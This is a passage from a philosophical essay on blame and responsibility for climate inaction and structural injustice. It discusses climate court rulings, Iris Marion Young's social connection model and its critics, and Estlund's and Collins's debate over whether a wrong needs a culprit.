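Governments have tried a version of the systemic defence in court, arguing that their country emits too little to matter. The best-known attempt failed in December 2019, in a case brought by the Urgenda Foundation, an environmental group. The Dutch Supreme Court upheld an order that the state cut emissions by at least 25 per cent from 1990 levels by the end of 2020. The Netherlands produces well under one per cent of the world's emissions, but the court held that each country is "responsible for its part". EJIL: Talk!'s *Fair Share Obligations in Climate Change Litigation* (2026) lists courts in Australia, Belgium, Germany and South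 Korea that have also rejected this "drop in the ocean" argument.

The International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, addressed the same problem among states in an advisory opinion of 23 July 2025. It said that the ordinary rules of state responsibility apply to climate harm, and that scientists can work out each state's total contribution, including its past emissions. According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Apportioning Historical Responsibility After the ICJ's Climate Advisory Opinion* (2026), the court found that the involvement of many wrongdoing states "creates no legal impediment" to holding one of them responsible. When several states together cause an injury, a court can allocate part of the injury to each.

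The judges did not say how to calculate a state's share, and a state that wants reparation must still show a sufficiently direct and certain causal link between the wrongful conduct and the damage. The opinion is not binding, though the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution in late May 2026 to implement it, as the International Bar Association's *Climate crisis* reports.

In January 2026 the District Court of The Hague went further than the Dutch Supreme Court had. It ruled that the Netherlands had violated the human rights of people on Bonaire, a Caribbean island that is part of the country, by doing too little to cut emissions and to protect them from climate change. It found that this amounted to discrimination. The court also faulted the state for not working out its own emission allowance from the world's remaining carbon budget, which was 500 billion tonnes of CO2 from the start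 of 2020 for an even chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C. The case is under appeal.

Australia's High Court followed in October, ruling against the coal company MACH Energy in a local group's case over a mine. *Two High Courts Grapple With Climate Accountability* (Merner, 2026) says that more than 215 climate cases against governments have reached countries' highest courts since 2015, and that over half of the outcomes favoured climate action. Merner works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns on the issue, but even a much lower success rate would show that judges don't regard a small share of emissions as a complete defence.

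These rulings reject an inference much like the one in the systemic defence. The Dutch judges needed to find only that the Netherlands controlled its own emissions and had a duty to reduce them, not that it controlled the climate. That reasoning is good outside a courtroom too. It doesn't follow from the rulings that the Netherlands deserves moral blame, because judges decide whether a state has broken a legal duty, and a state can do that without acting badly, such as by misreading an unclear treaty in good faith. A government can also act disgracefully within the law, for example by lobbying to weaken a treaty before signing it.

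The difference between the two kinds of responsibility is clearest under strict liability, where someone who causes damage must pay for it regardless of fault. Petersson discusses Torbjörn Tännsjö's suggestion that we could hold whole populations responsible on the same basis. He replies that courts use strict liability mainly to compensate victims and prevent harm, setting aside the question of guilt. Sanctions against a nation may be justified in the same way, but that wouldn't show that the nation is morally to blame.

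The climate rulings are closer to moral judgment than that, since they depend on whether a state took reasonable care. Even so, a court order binds the state whoever is in office. If the Bonaire ruling is upheld on appeal, the ministers who have to obey it may not be the ones who neglected the island, and some of the taxpayers who pay for its sea defences will have been children at the time.

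## Responsibility for unjust structures without blame

A taxpayer who helps pay for Bonaire's sea defences in 2045 may have been at primary school when ministers neglected the island. She shares the burden of putting things right, though she deserves no blame. The political theorist Iris Marion Young thought most of us bear a similar responsibility for the injustices that social structures produce, except that we must change the structures rather than pay damages. Young agreed with defenders of the systemic view that these injustices often have no culprit, but she held nearly everyone responsible for ending them.

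### Sandy's search for a flat

In *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice*, Young (2003) describes Sandy, a single mother of two who works as a sales clerk in a suburban mall. A developer buys her run-down building in the city centre to turn it into condominiums, so she has to move. She already spends more than three hours a day on buses and wants to live nearer work, but she can't afford the few flats there. Most of the suburban flats she can afford are on the far side of the city, so she puts her savings into a down payment on a car. The wait for a housing subsidy is about two years. After two months she finds a one-bedroom flat forty-five minutes' drive from the mall. The children will have the bedroom, and she will sleep on a fold-out bed. But the landlord asks for a deposit of three months' rent, as landlords there usually do, and she no longer has the money. She now faces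 homelessness.

Nobody in the story treats Sandy badly. An agent at a flat-finding service even goes out of his way to arrange viewings for her. Yet Young thinks she suffers an injustice, because her trouble is neither her own fault nor bad luck like a lightning strike. Anyone could have predicted that a prosperous city with little non-profit housing would have too few cheap flats. (David Estlund has since used the same story to ask whether a situation can be unjust if nobody in it did wrong.)

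The shortage comes from many ordinary decisions that reinforce each other. Families move to the suburbs because they think life is safer and more comfortable there. Shops and good schools follow them, and the city neighbourhoods they leave lose money and services, which makes their belief more accurate. Planners' past decisions also fix the routes of roads and railways for decades. Sandy prefers the suburbs too, and her preference helps in a very small way to keep rents higher than she can pay.

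### Two models of responsibility

In courts and in everyday life, people usually follow what Young calls the *liability model*. They look for the agent whose action caused a harm, and blame that agent if the action was voluntary and informed. Young includes strict liability in this model because it also involves looking back for a particular party, and finding one usually clears the other suspects.

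She did not want to abolish the model. She would punish banks that refuse to lend in whole neighbourhoods and landlords who let their buildings rot. But she thought no one was to blame for the general shortage of cheap housing. The landlord who sold Sandy's building could have kept it or found her another flat, but neither law nor custom requires landlords to do so. Young professionals who want to live in the city centre give developers a reason to convert old buildings, often without realising it.

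She says she doesn't blame these people because we can't trace any specific part of the outcome to what one of them did. That reason is too weak, since we can't trace a particular moment of a victim's pain to one of Parfit's thousand torturers either, and they are all to blame. A better reason, also in her lecture, is that many of these people hardly know what they are contributing to and all of them are following rules that nearly everyone accepts. This is a good excuse for a couple buying their first flat, but a worse one for an investor who has read the research on displacement and buys the whole floor.

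Young died in 2006, and her fullest account appeared in 2011 in her book *Responsibility for Justice*. There she set against the liability model a *social connection model*, in which people are responsible for an unjust structure because their actions help to keep it going, whether or not they did anything wrong. Beck lists its five features:

1. It does not single out culprits. If one landlord turns out to have discriminated against tenants, everyone else is still as responsible for the shortage as before.
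2. It calls normal conditions into question. A court treats a crime as a departure from an acceptable background, but a zoning rule or a three-month deposit may be part of an unjust background.
3. It is more forward-looking than backward-looking. People study the history of a housing market to learn how to change it, rather than to decide whom to punish.
4. The responsibility is shared. Each person bears it personally, but along with everyone else who takes part.
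5. People can discharge it only through collective action, because no homeowner can change a housing market alone.

On this view Sandy is responsible too. Young meant that people in Sandy's position should often lead the effort to change things, because they have the most at stake and know best how a proposed remedy would affect them. But Sandy has two children and a full-time job, and she spends three hours a day on buses, so she has an excellent excuse if she can't attend meetings.

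### Deciding what to do

Nobody can work on every injustice they are connected to, so Young offered four considerations for deciding what to do: a person's *power* to influence the structure, the *privilege* she gains from it, her *interest* in changing it, and her *collective ability*, meaning her access to organisations that can already act together. Young's example of collective ability was the American students who campaigned against sweatshops around 2000. They had little power as shoppers, but they persuaded several of their universities to support efforts to monitor working conditions in factories.

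The four considerations can conflict. States that export oil and gas have great power over the climate and, as Beck points out, strong financial reasons not to use it. Young had noticed this problem and answered that people with less power must put pressure on those with more.

Christian Barry and Luara Ferracioli object that even with these considerations the model is too vague to guide anyone's actions. *Reimagining Justice Beyond Blame* (Guljar, 2026) defends Young with the example of a woman worried about exploited labour. She has little power as a shopper, but she belongs to a union and benefits from low prices. The workers themselves have the most at stake, so she decides to support their campaign rather than start one for them. The considerations do guide her choice, but another shopper could apply the same four and reach the self-serving conclusion that someone else is better placed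 to act.

Erck, in *Taking responsibility responsibly*, limits people's freedom of choice in another way. She argues that anyone who takes on a structural injustice must make a reasonable effort to find its causes, including by comparing rival explanations. A man who campaigns against plastic straws for ten years because he believes they are a main cause of global warming has not met his responsibility, however hard he worked, if a little reading would have corrected him.

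### Applying the model to climate change

Young mentioned global warming only in passing, and Goodhart notes in *Climate Change and the Politics of Responsibility* that others had to apply her model to it. Sardo (2023) does so in *Responsibility for climate justice*, arguing that the responsibility is political rather than moral. He thinks climate change is a structural injustice because poorer countries have emitted much less, face greater danger and have less money to adapt. The people most at risk also have little say in the economic order that produces the emissions.

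Sardo holds that we are responsible because we take part in carbon-intensive institutions and benefit from them, regardless of how much harm each of us has caused or could prevent. In his view, we meet this responsibility by joining with others to change those institutions. He accepts the slogan "system change not climate change" as a description of the scale of the task, but worries that without definite goals it obscures the role of individuals within an anonymous structure.

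Sardo's argument is useful because it removes the need to measure each person's contribution to warming in half-trillionths of a degree. A Sunday driver can't object that his drive makes no difference, because the argument doesn't depend on its making one. But a warehouse worker and a consultant who flies thirty times a year both take part in a carbon economy, so we need Young's considerations of power and privilege to explain why the consultant should do more. Contributions also remain relevant, because it is hard to say what taking part means if it doesn't include contributing something through what people burn, buy or vote for.

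Goodhart doubts that the model is as political as its supporters say. If being connected to an injustice is enough to make each of us responsible, that is a moral claim, and politics comes in only when we act on it. He prefers to see responsibility as something people argue over and remake. His main example is the activists in kayaks who tried in 2015 to stop Shell's drilling equipment from leaving Seattle and Portland for the Arctic. In Portland, thirteen Greenpeace activists also hung from a bridge, and the protest delayed an icebreaker for two days. Shell abandoned its Alaskan exploration that September but denied that the protests had influenced the decision. Goodhart thinks such activists are trying to change what the public expects of oil companies, which is more than carrying out a duty that everyone already recognises.

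That is a good description of what activists do, but it also fits their opponents. When BP invited people to calculate their carbon footprints, it was also trying to change whom the public held responsible. To say that the kayakers were right and BP was wrong, we need reasons that don't depend on which of them persuaded more people. Goodhart does not claim that his account provides such reasons.

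### What follows from neglecting the duty

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum made the main objection to Young, and repeated it in her foreword to *Responsibility for Justice*. Suppose that in 2016 a citizen had a responsibility to join others in pressing for a better climate policy. She knew the facts and had the time, but did nothing for ten years. In 2016 her responsibility was only about what she should do in the future, but her failure to do it is now in the past. Nussbaum says that such a person is "guilty of not having shouldered her responsibility" (quoted in Guljar).

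This objection is especially important for climate inaction, because the accusation is that people failed to act. If responsibility concerned only future action, a government that promised in 2006, 2016 and 2026 to do better could never be blamed for the years in which it had failed to do so. We don't treat other duties this way. A father who has missed ten years of school plays is still responsible for missing them, even if he comes to the next one.

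Nussbaum's objection is compatible with much of Young's view. The citizen is to blame for doing nothing when she could have helped, but not for the floods or for the structure, which existed before she was born. So Young may be right that no one deserves blame merely for being connected to an injustice, even if some people deserve it for how they responded.

Beck considers the reply that Young left people free to choose how to act. If there are a hundred acceptable ways to help, we usually can't blame someone for skipping a particular march, but we can blame her for doing nothing or far too little. We can also blame people for acts that make an injustice worse, such as spending a fortune on lobbying against environmental laws. According to Marin's *Structural Responsibility* (2024), the political theorist Catherine Lu goes further, holding that everyone who contributes to an injustice and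 neglects the duty to change it is blameworthy. This is too strict as a general rule because it leaves out excuses, several of which apply to Sandy.

Young wrote that we shouldn't blame people who try to correct an injustice and fail, but she conceded that people "can and should be criticised for not taking action". Beck asks why this criticism can never include blame, and Young has no good answer. She also thought that blame makes people defensive. That may be a reason not to express blame, but it doesn't show that nobody deserves it.

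Arendt also gives Young little support, although Young relied on her for the contrast between guilt and responsibility. Arendt held that complete powerlessness is an excuse, and Beck infers that she thought people with some power could be blameworthy for refusing political responsibility. That seems right, because people need an excuse only for something they could be blamed for.

### A recent defence

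Guljar gives three replies to Nussbaum. First, asking "what is my part in changing this?" motivates people more effectively than guilt does, because guilt and shame often make them withdraw. Second, public pressure can hold the powerful to account even if they feel no guilt, as the campaign against sweatshops did. Third, unions and other organisations can deal with people who leave the work to others, so the model doesn't depend on everyone volunteering.

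All three replies are about how to get people to act, and they may be correct. But Nussbaum's argument also concerns what people deserve, and the citizen who did nothing for ten years deserves some blame even if telling her so would only annoy her. Guljar objects that Young's model is a different kind of theory from the liability model, so Nussbaum is wrong to judge it by the liability model's standards. Yet it is fair to ask what follows from neglecting any responsibility, and if nothing does, it is hard to see how the responsibility differs from a suggestion.

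Guljar proposes what the paper calls *transformative sanctions*, such as barring executives from office, making companies pay for a community's health checks, and publicly naming those responsible. These sanctions are meant to break up an unjust structure rather than give people what they deserve. A sanction is appropriate only if its target has the power to change the structure and benefits from it, the affected community wants the sanction, and the sanction would help people organise. In a case of industrial pollution, these conditions would allow sanctions on executives but not on junior staff.

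The proposal has the same problem as Admiral Byng's execution. Barring an executive who had tried for years to clean up the factory might unsettle the industry and please the community, but it would be unfair to her. Guljar would allow appeals and, in the pollution case, would bar only executives who "knowingly maintained harmful practices". That limit is sensible, but whether someone knew is one of the first things we ask when deciding if they deserve blame.

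### Criticism that is not blame

If some criticism really differs from blame, Young might have been able to explain her concession. Zheng (2021) argues in *Moral Criticism and Structural Injustice* that it does, using an idea from education. A driving examiner's *summative* assessment decides whether the learner passes, while an instructor's *formative* feedback is meant only to help the learner drive better. Blame is summative, and it is fair only if we are reasonably sure that a person did wrong and had no excuse. Formative criticism requires only that someone has fallen short of an ideal.

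Zheng thinks formative criticism suits most of the ways ordinary people take part in injustice. For example, a professor can take research leave only because her university hires badly paid temporary lecturers to cover her classes. Refusing the leave would not help them, and it would be odd to condemn her for taking it. A colleague can still ask whether she heard about the lecturers' rally yesterday. He doesn't need to be blameless to do this, just as an athlete can correct a faster teammate's technique. The consultant's niece could likewise mention that a night train now runs to one of the cities her uncle flies to.

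Zheng wants to replace blame only in part. When a union calls a strike or a movement calls a boycott, a vague duty to help becomes a definite one, and we can fairly blame some of the people who ignore it. Zheng also accepts that many people are blameworthy for their part in structural wrongs, especially the powerful, whom structures constrain less.

The distinction explains how we can criticise a woman who already does a great deal and could do a little more. It helps less with someone who has done nothing. Zheng grants that such a person may well be blameworthy, but says we may choose a gentler response, as a friend might. Formative criticism also seems out of place with political opponents, an objection Zheng calls "formidable". The oil executive who paid for a campaign to cast doubt on climate science, for example, wasn't trying to live up to an ideal of honesty. Zheng agrees that his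 victims may be justified in blaming him, and adds only that we should also leave him a way to reform.

### Acting within a structure and changing it

Beck keeps Young's idea that we have a special responsibility for structures but rejects her ban on blame. He replaces her two models with two forms of responsibility, distinguished by what people are supposed to do. *Interactional responsibility* concerns how we treat others within the existing rules, while *structural responsibility* concerns changing those rules. Both are forward-looking and backward-looking, both apply to companies and states as well as individuals, and we can blame people who neglect either. Someone who donates to a charity that shelters homeless people and campaigns for cheaper housing may fulfil both, but the two usually require different acts.

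For the climate, this means the consultant should fly less and also support policies that would cut everyone's emissions. Beck could agree with Sinnott-Armstrong that campaigning against Sunday drives matters more than giving them up, but he would add that meeting one responsibility does not cancel the other. He thinks the most important structural duty of big companies is to stop sabotaging good laws.

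Beck's division is clearer than Young's, though emissions fit it awkwardly. He defines interactional responsibility in terms of direct dealings with others, and the consultant has no direct dealings with a family who will lose their home to a flood in 2050. Beck still counts cutting emissions as interactional. We can accept this if "interactional" just means "within the present rules", but then the category also includes many of the remote and scattered harms that led Young to look for a new model.

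Marin uses the name "structural responsibility" for a different idea. She objects that Young describes political action as if people had to step outside their place in society and speak simply as citizens. Marin argues that people's place in society gives them a particular power, which they can use by refusing to behave as people in that place are supposed to. Her example is the Wages for Housework campaign of the 1970s, which called on women to demand pay for cooking, cleaning and raising children. Whether or not anyone paid, the demand presented housework as work rather than as an expression of love, and only the people expected to do it for nothing could have made the point in that way.

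Something similar might work for the climate. Suppose the warehouse staff demanded pay for the hours they spend driving to work. They would be treating the commute as part of the job and showing that the company had saved money on cheap land by passing travel costs on to them. The company might then pay for a staff bus.

Marin thinks people have this responsibility because they can disrupt the structure, and that benefiting from it is not enough. But power can't fully explain the responsibility. A housewife with a violent husband may have as much power to disrupt the structure as her neighbour, and much more to lose by using it. The power also belongs mainly to groups. If one warehouse worker demands pay for his drive, his manager will probably refuse, and the worker hardly deserves blame for not asking.

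### Agents who could change the structure

Several of Young's successors restrict her ban on blame to ordinary people. Marin reports that Alasia Nuti would hold states and other powerful agents morally responsible for structural injustice, but not individuals, because each contributes almost nothing. The division is attractive, but the size of a contribution is a poor reason for it, as the example of the torturers shows. A better reason is that a state can change the rules without undue hardship, while a motorist can't change them without a great deal of help.

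In a 2024 chapter, Maeve McKeown bases a similar division on whether anyone could have changed the structure. She calls structural injustice *pure* if no agent has the power to end it, *avoidable* if powerful agents could end it and don't, and *deliberate* if they keep it going because they gain from it. It is appropriate to blame powerful agents in the avoidable and deliberate cases. Marin objects that McKeown treats power mainly as power over other people, which hides what subordinate groups can do together. That may be a fair criticism of an account of social change, but it matters less for deciding whom to blame, since the power to give orders usually brings more control, and often better information, than the power to join a protest.

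If McKeown is right, an injustice isn't necessarily pure just because nobody the victim meets has behaved badly. Sandy's final obstacle is a deposit of three months' rent. A landlord who asked for less would have helped only his own tenants, but a legislature can change the rule for everyone, as New York State did in 2019 when it limited most deposits to one month's rent. Legislators who know that large deposits make families homeless, and leave the rule alone because landlords pay for their campaigns, are in a different moral position from the agent who arranged Sandy's viewings.

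States also create some of these conditions. Guljar describes the labour lawyer Virginia Mantouvalou's discussion of a British agency worker called Marcell. His employers break no law, but employment rules give him little security and benefit rules make it hard for him to refuse bad work. Mantouvalou says the authorities "know or ought to know" that they are making such people easier to exploit. Energy ministries that keep subsidising fossil fuels are in much the same position, because they wrote the rules that motorists and companies follow, and their own scientists have warned them of the result for decades.

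## Whether a wrong needs a culprit

We can easily blame a ministry that keeps subsidising fossil fuels after its own scientists have warned it. If every ministry, company, minister and motorist had a full excuse, no one would deserve blame for global warming, but people would still lose their homes to floods. We could regret those losses, as we regret those from an earthquake, but it is less clear that we could condemn them as a wrong.

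Whether a loss is a wrong or only bad luck matters to the victims. A farmer who loses her field to the sea needs help either way. But if her loss is only bad luck, her resentment is a mistake, like anger at a stone she stubbed her toe on.

### Estlund's dilemma

In *What's Unjust about Structural Injustice?*, David Estlund (2024) argues that believers in structural injustice face a dilemma. If injustice requires culprits, the idea misses many of the cases it was meant for, such as lasting racial inequalities that we cannot trace fully to anyone's misconduct. If injustice doesn't require culprits, the idea covers those cases, but it is then unclear what warrants "grievance attitudes" such as resentment, indignation, righteous anger and moral shame about one's society.

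The question of whether a wrong needs a culprit is older than the academic debate. In the 2020 draft of *What's Unjust About Structural Injustice?*, Estlund notes that in 1971 Catholic bishops were moving towards counting unjust institutions as a kind of sin. Pope John Paul II later accepted that there are sinful structures, but insisted that the sin ultimately belongs to individuals. Estlund doesn't assume that the pope was right, because that would beg the question against Young, who thought that Sandy, the mother who couldn't find a flat, had suffered a moral wrong without a wrongdoer.

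### The hurricane comparison

He argues instead from natural disasters. A condition that someone calls structurally unjust, described without its causes, could also result from a disaster. For example, single mothers in a city might be unable to afford to live near their work because a hurricane flattened the cheap flats and spared the expensive ones. If nobody could have prevented the damage, the mothers would have nothing to resent. So the condition alone doesn't warrant resentment, and if Sandy's resentment is warranted, something about how her situation arose must explain why.

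The draft applies the same argument to power. A hurricane destroys the police force in a town called Plainville, and for several years strong residents can rob weak ones without fear of punishment. On the philosopher Philip Pettit's theory, the strong now dominate the weak even if they never rob anyone, because they could do so with impunity. But the storm created this situation, and the weak have no grievance about it yet.

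Suppose the sun had grown slightly brighter and warmed the earth as much as our emissions have. The same islands would flood, and we might owe the islanders just as much help, but they could not resent the warming itself.

This argument proves less than it may seem to. Bruises can come from falls, but that doesn't show that nobody should resent a bruise from a punch. People who call climate change unjust have its causes in mind. Estlund allows for this, and asks what a social cause adds if it doesn't add a culprit. A punch adds the person who threw it. Without such a person, he writes, it is "far from clear, to me, how this would go" (quoted in Stephanie Collins, *Rage Against the Machine*).

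### Overlooked culprits

One way to avoid the dilemma is to look harder for culprits. In the draft, Estlund complains that Young cleared the people Sandy met but said too little about officials, lobbyists, voters and people who didn't bother to vote. He adds that good intentions don't always clear someone, since an employer who denies a mother a job "for her own good" still wrongs her. People can also be culpable for negligent acts or omissions.

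The dead can be culprits too. If a builder ignored the safety code and his building collapses decades later, he has wronged the people inside, even if he died before some of them were born. Estlund thinks much of today's racial inequality is like this. Someone born in 2010 who loses her home to a flood could likewise resent an oil executive who spread doubt about climate science in the 1990s and died in 2005.

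People who neglect a duty to repair an injustice are also culprits, but Estlund points out that their neglect can't explain why the situation was unjust before they neglected it. He calls this the "unjust already" problem. It is less serious for climate inaction, because much of the accusation is that people failed to prevent a harm. A lifeguard who ignores a drowning swimmer does wrong, even if the swimmer had suffered no injustice before then.

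The draft left open whether there can be a wrong without a culprit and, for simplicity, considered only individuals as culprits. The published article allows that organisations can be culprits too. According to Collins, the article ends by suggesting that the best we can hope for is to find many culprits, admit that the rest of the situation is bad, and resent only what the culprits did. Estlund concedes that this leaves the idea of structural injustice "rough and disunified".

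Collins finds this unsatisfying because the culprits may be too few, or not culpable enough, to deserve anger that matches how bad the situation is. But List's point about the ferry disaster applies here too, since there is no guarantee that the two will match.

### Two doctors

In the article's test case, as Collins reports it, a patient will die unless someone operates today. Dr Slice can cut him open but can't close the wound, and Dr Patch can close it but can't cut. Neither is willing to help. Slice would be wrong to cut when Patch won't close the wound, and Patch has nothing to close if Slice doesn't cut. The patient therefore dies even though each doctor does the right thing given what the other will do.

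We might say that each doctor's refusal excuses the other, though it is closer to a justification, since Slice is right to put the scalpel down. In Estlund's example the patient is black and both doctors are unwilling because they are racists, so they deserve blame for their attitudes. But a racist attitude seems much less serious than letting a man die, and his family will probably feel that his death was also a wrong.

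Estlund had earlier proposed plural requirements, which apply to a set of people together and not to any of them alone. On this view, the two doctors ought to have operated. This fits the family's sense that something that ought to have happened didn't, but it doesn't identify anyone for them to resent, because the pair is not an agent.

The example also depends on what the doctors know. As with the passengers on the train, a doctor who never asks whether the other would help is at fault for not asking, but one who sincerely offers to help is not. Each doctor escapes blame for the death only if neither can be persuaded to help and both know this.

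One large country's emissions cuts prevent some warming even if another large country makes none. Its government is therefore in a different position from Slice and Patch, because half an operation would leave their patient with an open wound. Governments sometimes talk as if the two positions were the same. If two large countries each decline to cut their emissions because the other won't, each can point to the other's refusal, as Slice and Patch can, while people die. But these governments are more like two doctors who could each save half the patients on a ward, even if the other went home.

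A few climate projects do resemble the operation. An undersea power cable is useless unless the countries at both ends connect it, so neither has reason to lay its half alone. But a government can offer to build its half if its neighbour does the same. A minister who makes that offer sincerely deserves less blame than one who is relieved when the neighbour says no.

A government also can't excuse itself by citing its own unwillingness. Estlund's *Precis of Utopophobia*, a summary of his 2020 book, discusses a professor who ought to accept a writing task and complete it. If he isn't going to write anything, perhaps he should turn the task down, but only because he is failing to do what he ought to do. Similarly, a government that knows it would ignore a climate treaty may be right not to sign it, but it is still at fault for being unwilling to comply.

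### Anger at a structure

Collins doubts that the case of the two doctors is an example of structural injustice. Their racism may have nothing to do with their positions in society, and both of them might be black. She would count the case as structural only if their roles reliably steered them towards refusing, reducing their blame but leaving them some choice.

Collins's larger disagreement with Estlund is about what a structure is. He treats it as a state of affairs, such as a shortage of cheap flats, which has causes separate from itself. Collins thinks that Young and the philosopher Sally Haslanger mean an object that consists of people in roles, much as a statue consists of clay. Relations of power, authority and vulnerability connect the roles. When a landlord retires, another takes over and the structure survives. A hurricane could cause the same shortage or, as in Plainville, create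 a structure in this sense, but it could not be one. If the strong still dominate the weak twenty years later, the residents are keeping the structure going.

Collins then distinguishes the *target* of anger from its *audience*. Suppose tenants march through a city to protest against its housing system. The target of their anger is the system, which can't hear them, and the audience is the landlords, planners and voters whose conduct sustains it. The march may make these people more sensitive to the tenants' situation, bring them closer to agreement about what is wrong, and show that the marchers are committed to a fairer rule. These are among the purposes that philosophers have proposed for blame, and Collins argues that anger can be warranted if it serves one or more of them. A machine can be dangerous even if none of its screws is, and similarly, anger at the system needn't extend to each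 landlord.

Collins doesn't think that people in these roles are generally culprits, because almost everything they could do helps to keep some unjust structure going, and they could avoid this only by living apart from society. Marin objects to accounts that treat structures mainly as constraints, and argues that people can use their positions to disrupt a structure. If Marin is right, people have more choice than Collins allows, and some of them may be culprits after all. More of the anger could then be directed at particular people.

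Another objection is that when we blame something, we ask it for an answer, such as an apology or a justification, which a structure can't give. Collins replies that people can answer on its behalf, as a head of government can apologise for something the state did centuries ago. But a head of government can do this because her office lets her speak for the state, and no landlord or anyone else holds an office that lets them apologise for the housing market.

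### Whether the anger is warranted or only useful

Shooting Admiral Byng may have been useful, but that didn't make him guilty. Collins anticipates this kind of objection and replies that she counts only the good effects of anger that are the point of blame. This helps with Byng, if frightening other admirals is not the point of blame, but not with a town that wrongly believes a clerk has stolen its flood relief money. The town's anger at her may teach children that theft is wrong and show the flood victims that their neighbours care about them. These effects match, or nearly match, purposes of blame on Collins's list, but the clerk has done nothing to deserve the anger.

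Collins could add that the target must really be unjust, in the sense that makes resentment appropriate, but that is what Estlund asked her to explain.

Anger can also be warranted when it serves none of these purposes, as when a tortured prisoner hides his anger for the rest of his life.

The other part of Collins's account is that people make up structures and sustain them through their conduct. This does explain why anger at a structure makes more sense than anger at a hurricane. But a traffic jam also consists of drivers whose braking prolongs it, and it can outlast every driver who was in it at the start. People get angry at traffic jams, but few think the jam has wronged them, even if their anger might lead someone to keep a proper distance. Collins could reply that a jam lacks the relations of power found in a housing market, but she would then have to explain why power that nobody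 culpably misuses gives anyone a reason for resentment.

Her more modest proposal is easier to accept. Following the philosopher David Shoemaker, she suggests that even if structures can't deserve resentment, which responds to a lack of regard for others, they may still deserve contempt, disapproval or disappointment. A housing system has no attitude to tenants, but its rules can give no weight to their time and comfort, and we can despise the rules for that, much as we call a law contemptible.

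Timpe (2025), in *Anger and Moral Struggle in Response to Structural Injustice*, offers a different defence of anger at structures. He thinks it can be a fitting response to how things are, whether or not it does any good. He also points out that a good person may have to feel long-lasting anger even though it can cause stress, insomnia and high blood pressure, and may not put the injustice right. If so, anger can be warranted even when it does the angry person great harm, which counts against judging anger's warrant by its usefulness.

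Timpe's main example, however, involves many culprits. American law entitles disabled children to a suitable education, but a 2022 federal review found that only 21 states met the law's requirements, and parents often have to fight schools to get their children that education. Their anger seems fitting partly because schools are breaking the law, so the example is little help in judging anger when everyone has an excuse. In *The Politics of Grievance and Other Pathologies of Influence*, Wallace describes blame that involves resentment as a response to wrongful conduct, and on that view it would have nothing to respond to in such a case.

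### Later replies

In his talk *Is Purely Structural Wrong an Illusion?*, Estlund (2025) tried to explain why structures seem wrong even when nobody has done wrong. He compared this to the experience of someone who feels in danger on a ledge she knows is safe. Structures that look unjust closely resemble the results of favouritism, since some groups gain and others lose. We therefore ask who benefits, as if we were looking for a culprit. The explanation is plausible, but it doesn't show that the impression is false. We can test a ledge by putting weight on it, but we have no comparable test for whether a structure is wrong.

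Collins (2026) outlined her book in progress, *The Systemic Stance*, at a conference in July. She still holds that anger at an unjust system is fitting, but adds that systems can't have obligations because they can't make decisions. The obligations fall on people and organisations, starting from their positions in the system. On this view, the consultant who flies thirty times a year may be angry at the carbon economy, but he still has to do something about it. Even so, someone who accepts the systemic defence could agree with her about anger, since being angry at a system doesn't require blaming anyone in it.

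At the same conference, Russell (2026) proposed that citizens, and especially states and other powerful institutions, have duties to monitor and manage social systems. Failing in these duties can warrant blame even if nobody is culpable for directly causing the injustice. This avoids the "unjust already" problem, because a duty of oversight can exist before anything has gone wrong, as a building inspector's does. But Russell's account still relies on culprits, who are now the overseers. If they all had full excuses too, we would again have to ask what there was to resent.

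One could also reject resentment as the test of injustice. Resentment responds to people's motives, and structures fail the test because they have none. The draft mentions that Plato thought of an unjust society as malformed, and a society might be unjust in roughly the way that a knife is blunt. Estlund replies that this would greatly change what people usually mean by structural injustice, because its victims believe they have been wronged. He also doubts that it helps to define an unjust arrangement as one that nobody could justify to everyone affected, since we don't ask whether a hurricane is justifiable.

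Unlike a hurricane, the rules of an economy are something we can change, so it makes sense to ask whether we can justify keeping them. This seems the best way to assess whatever part of climate inaction really has no culprit. The farmer who lost her field could then call the rules unjust and demand better ones without finding someone to resent. If she did look for someone, she could start with the people who knew the harm the rules caused and paid to keep them.
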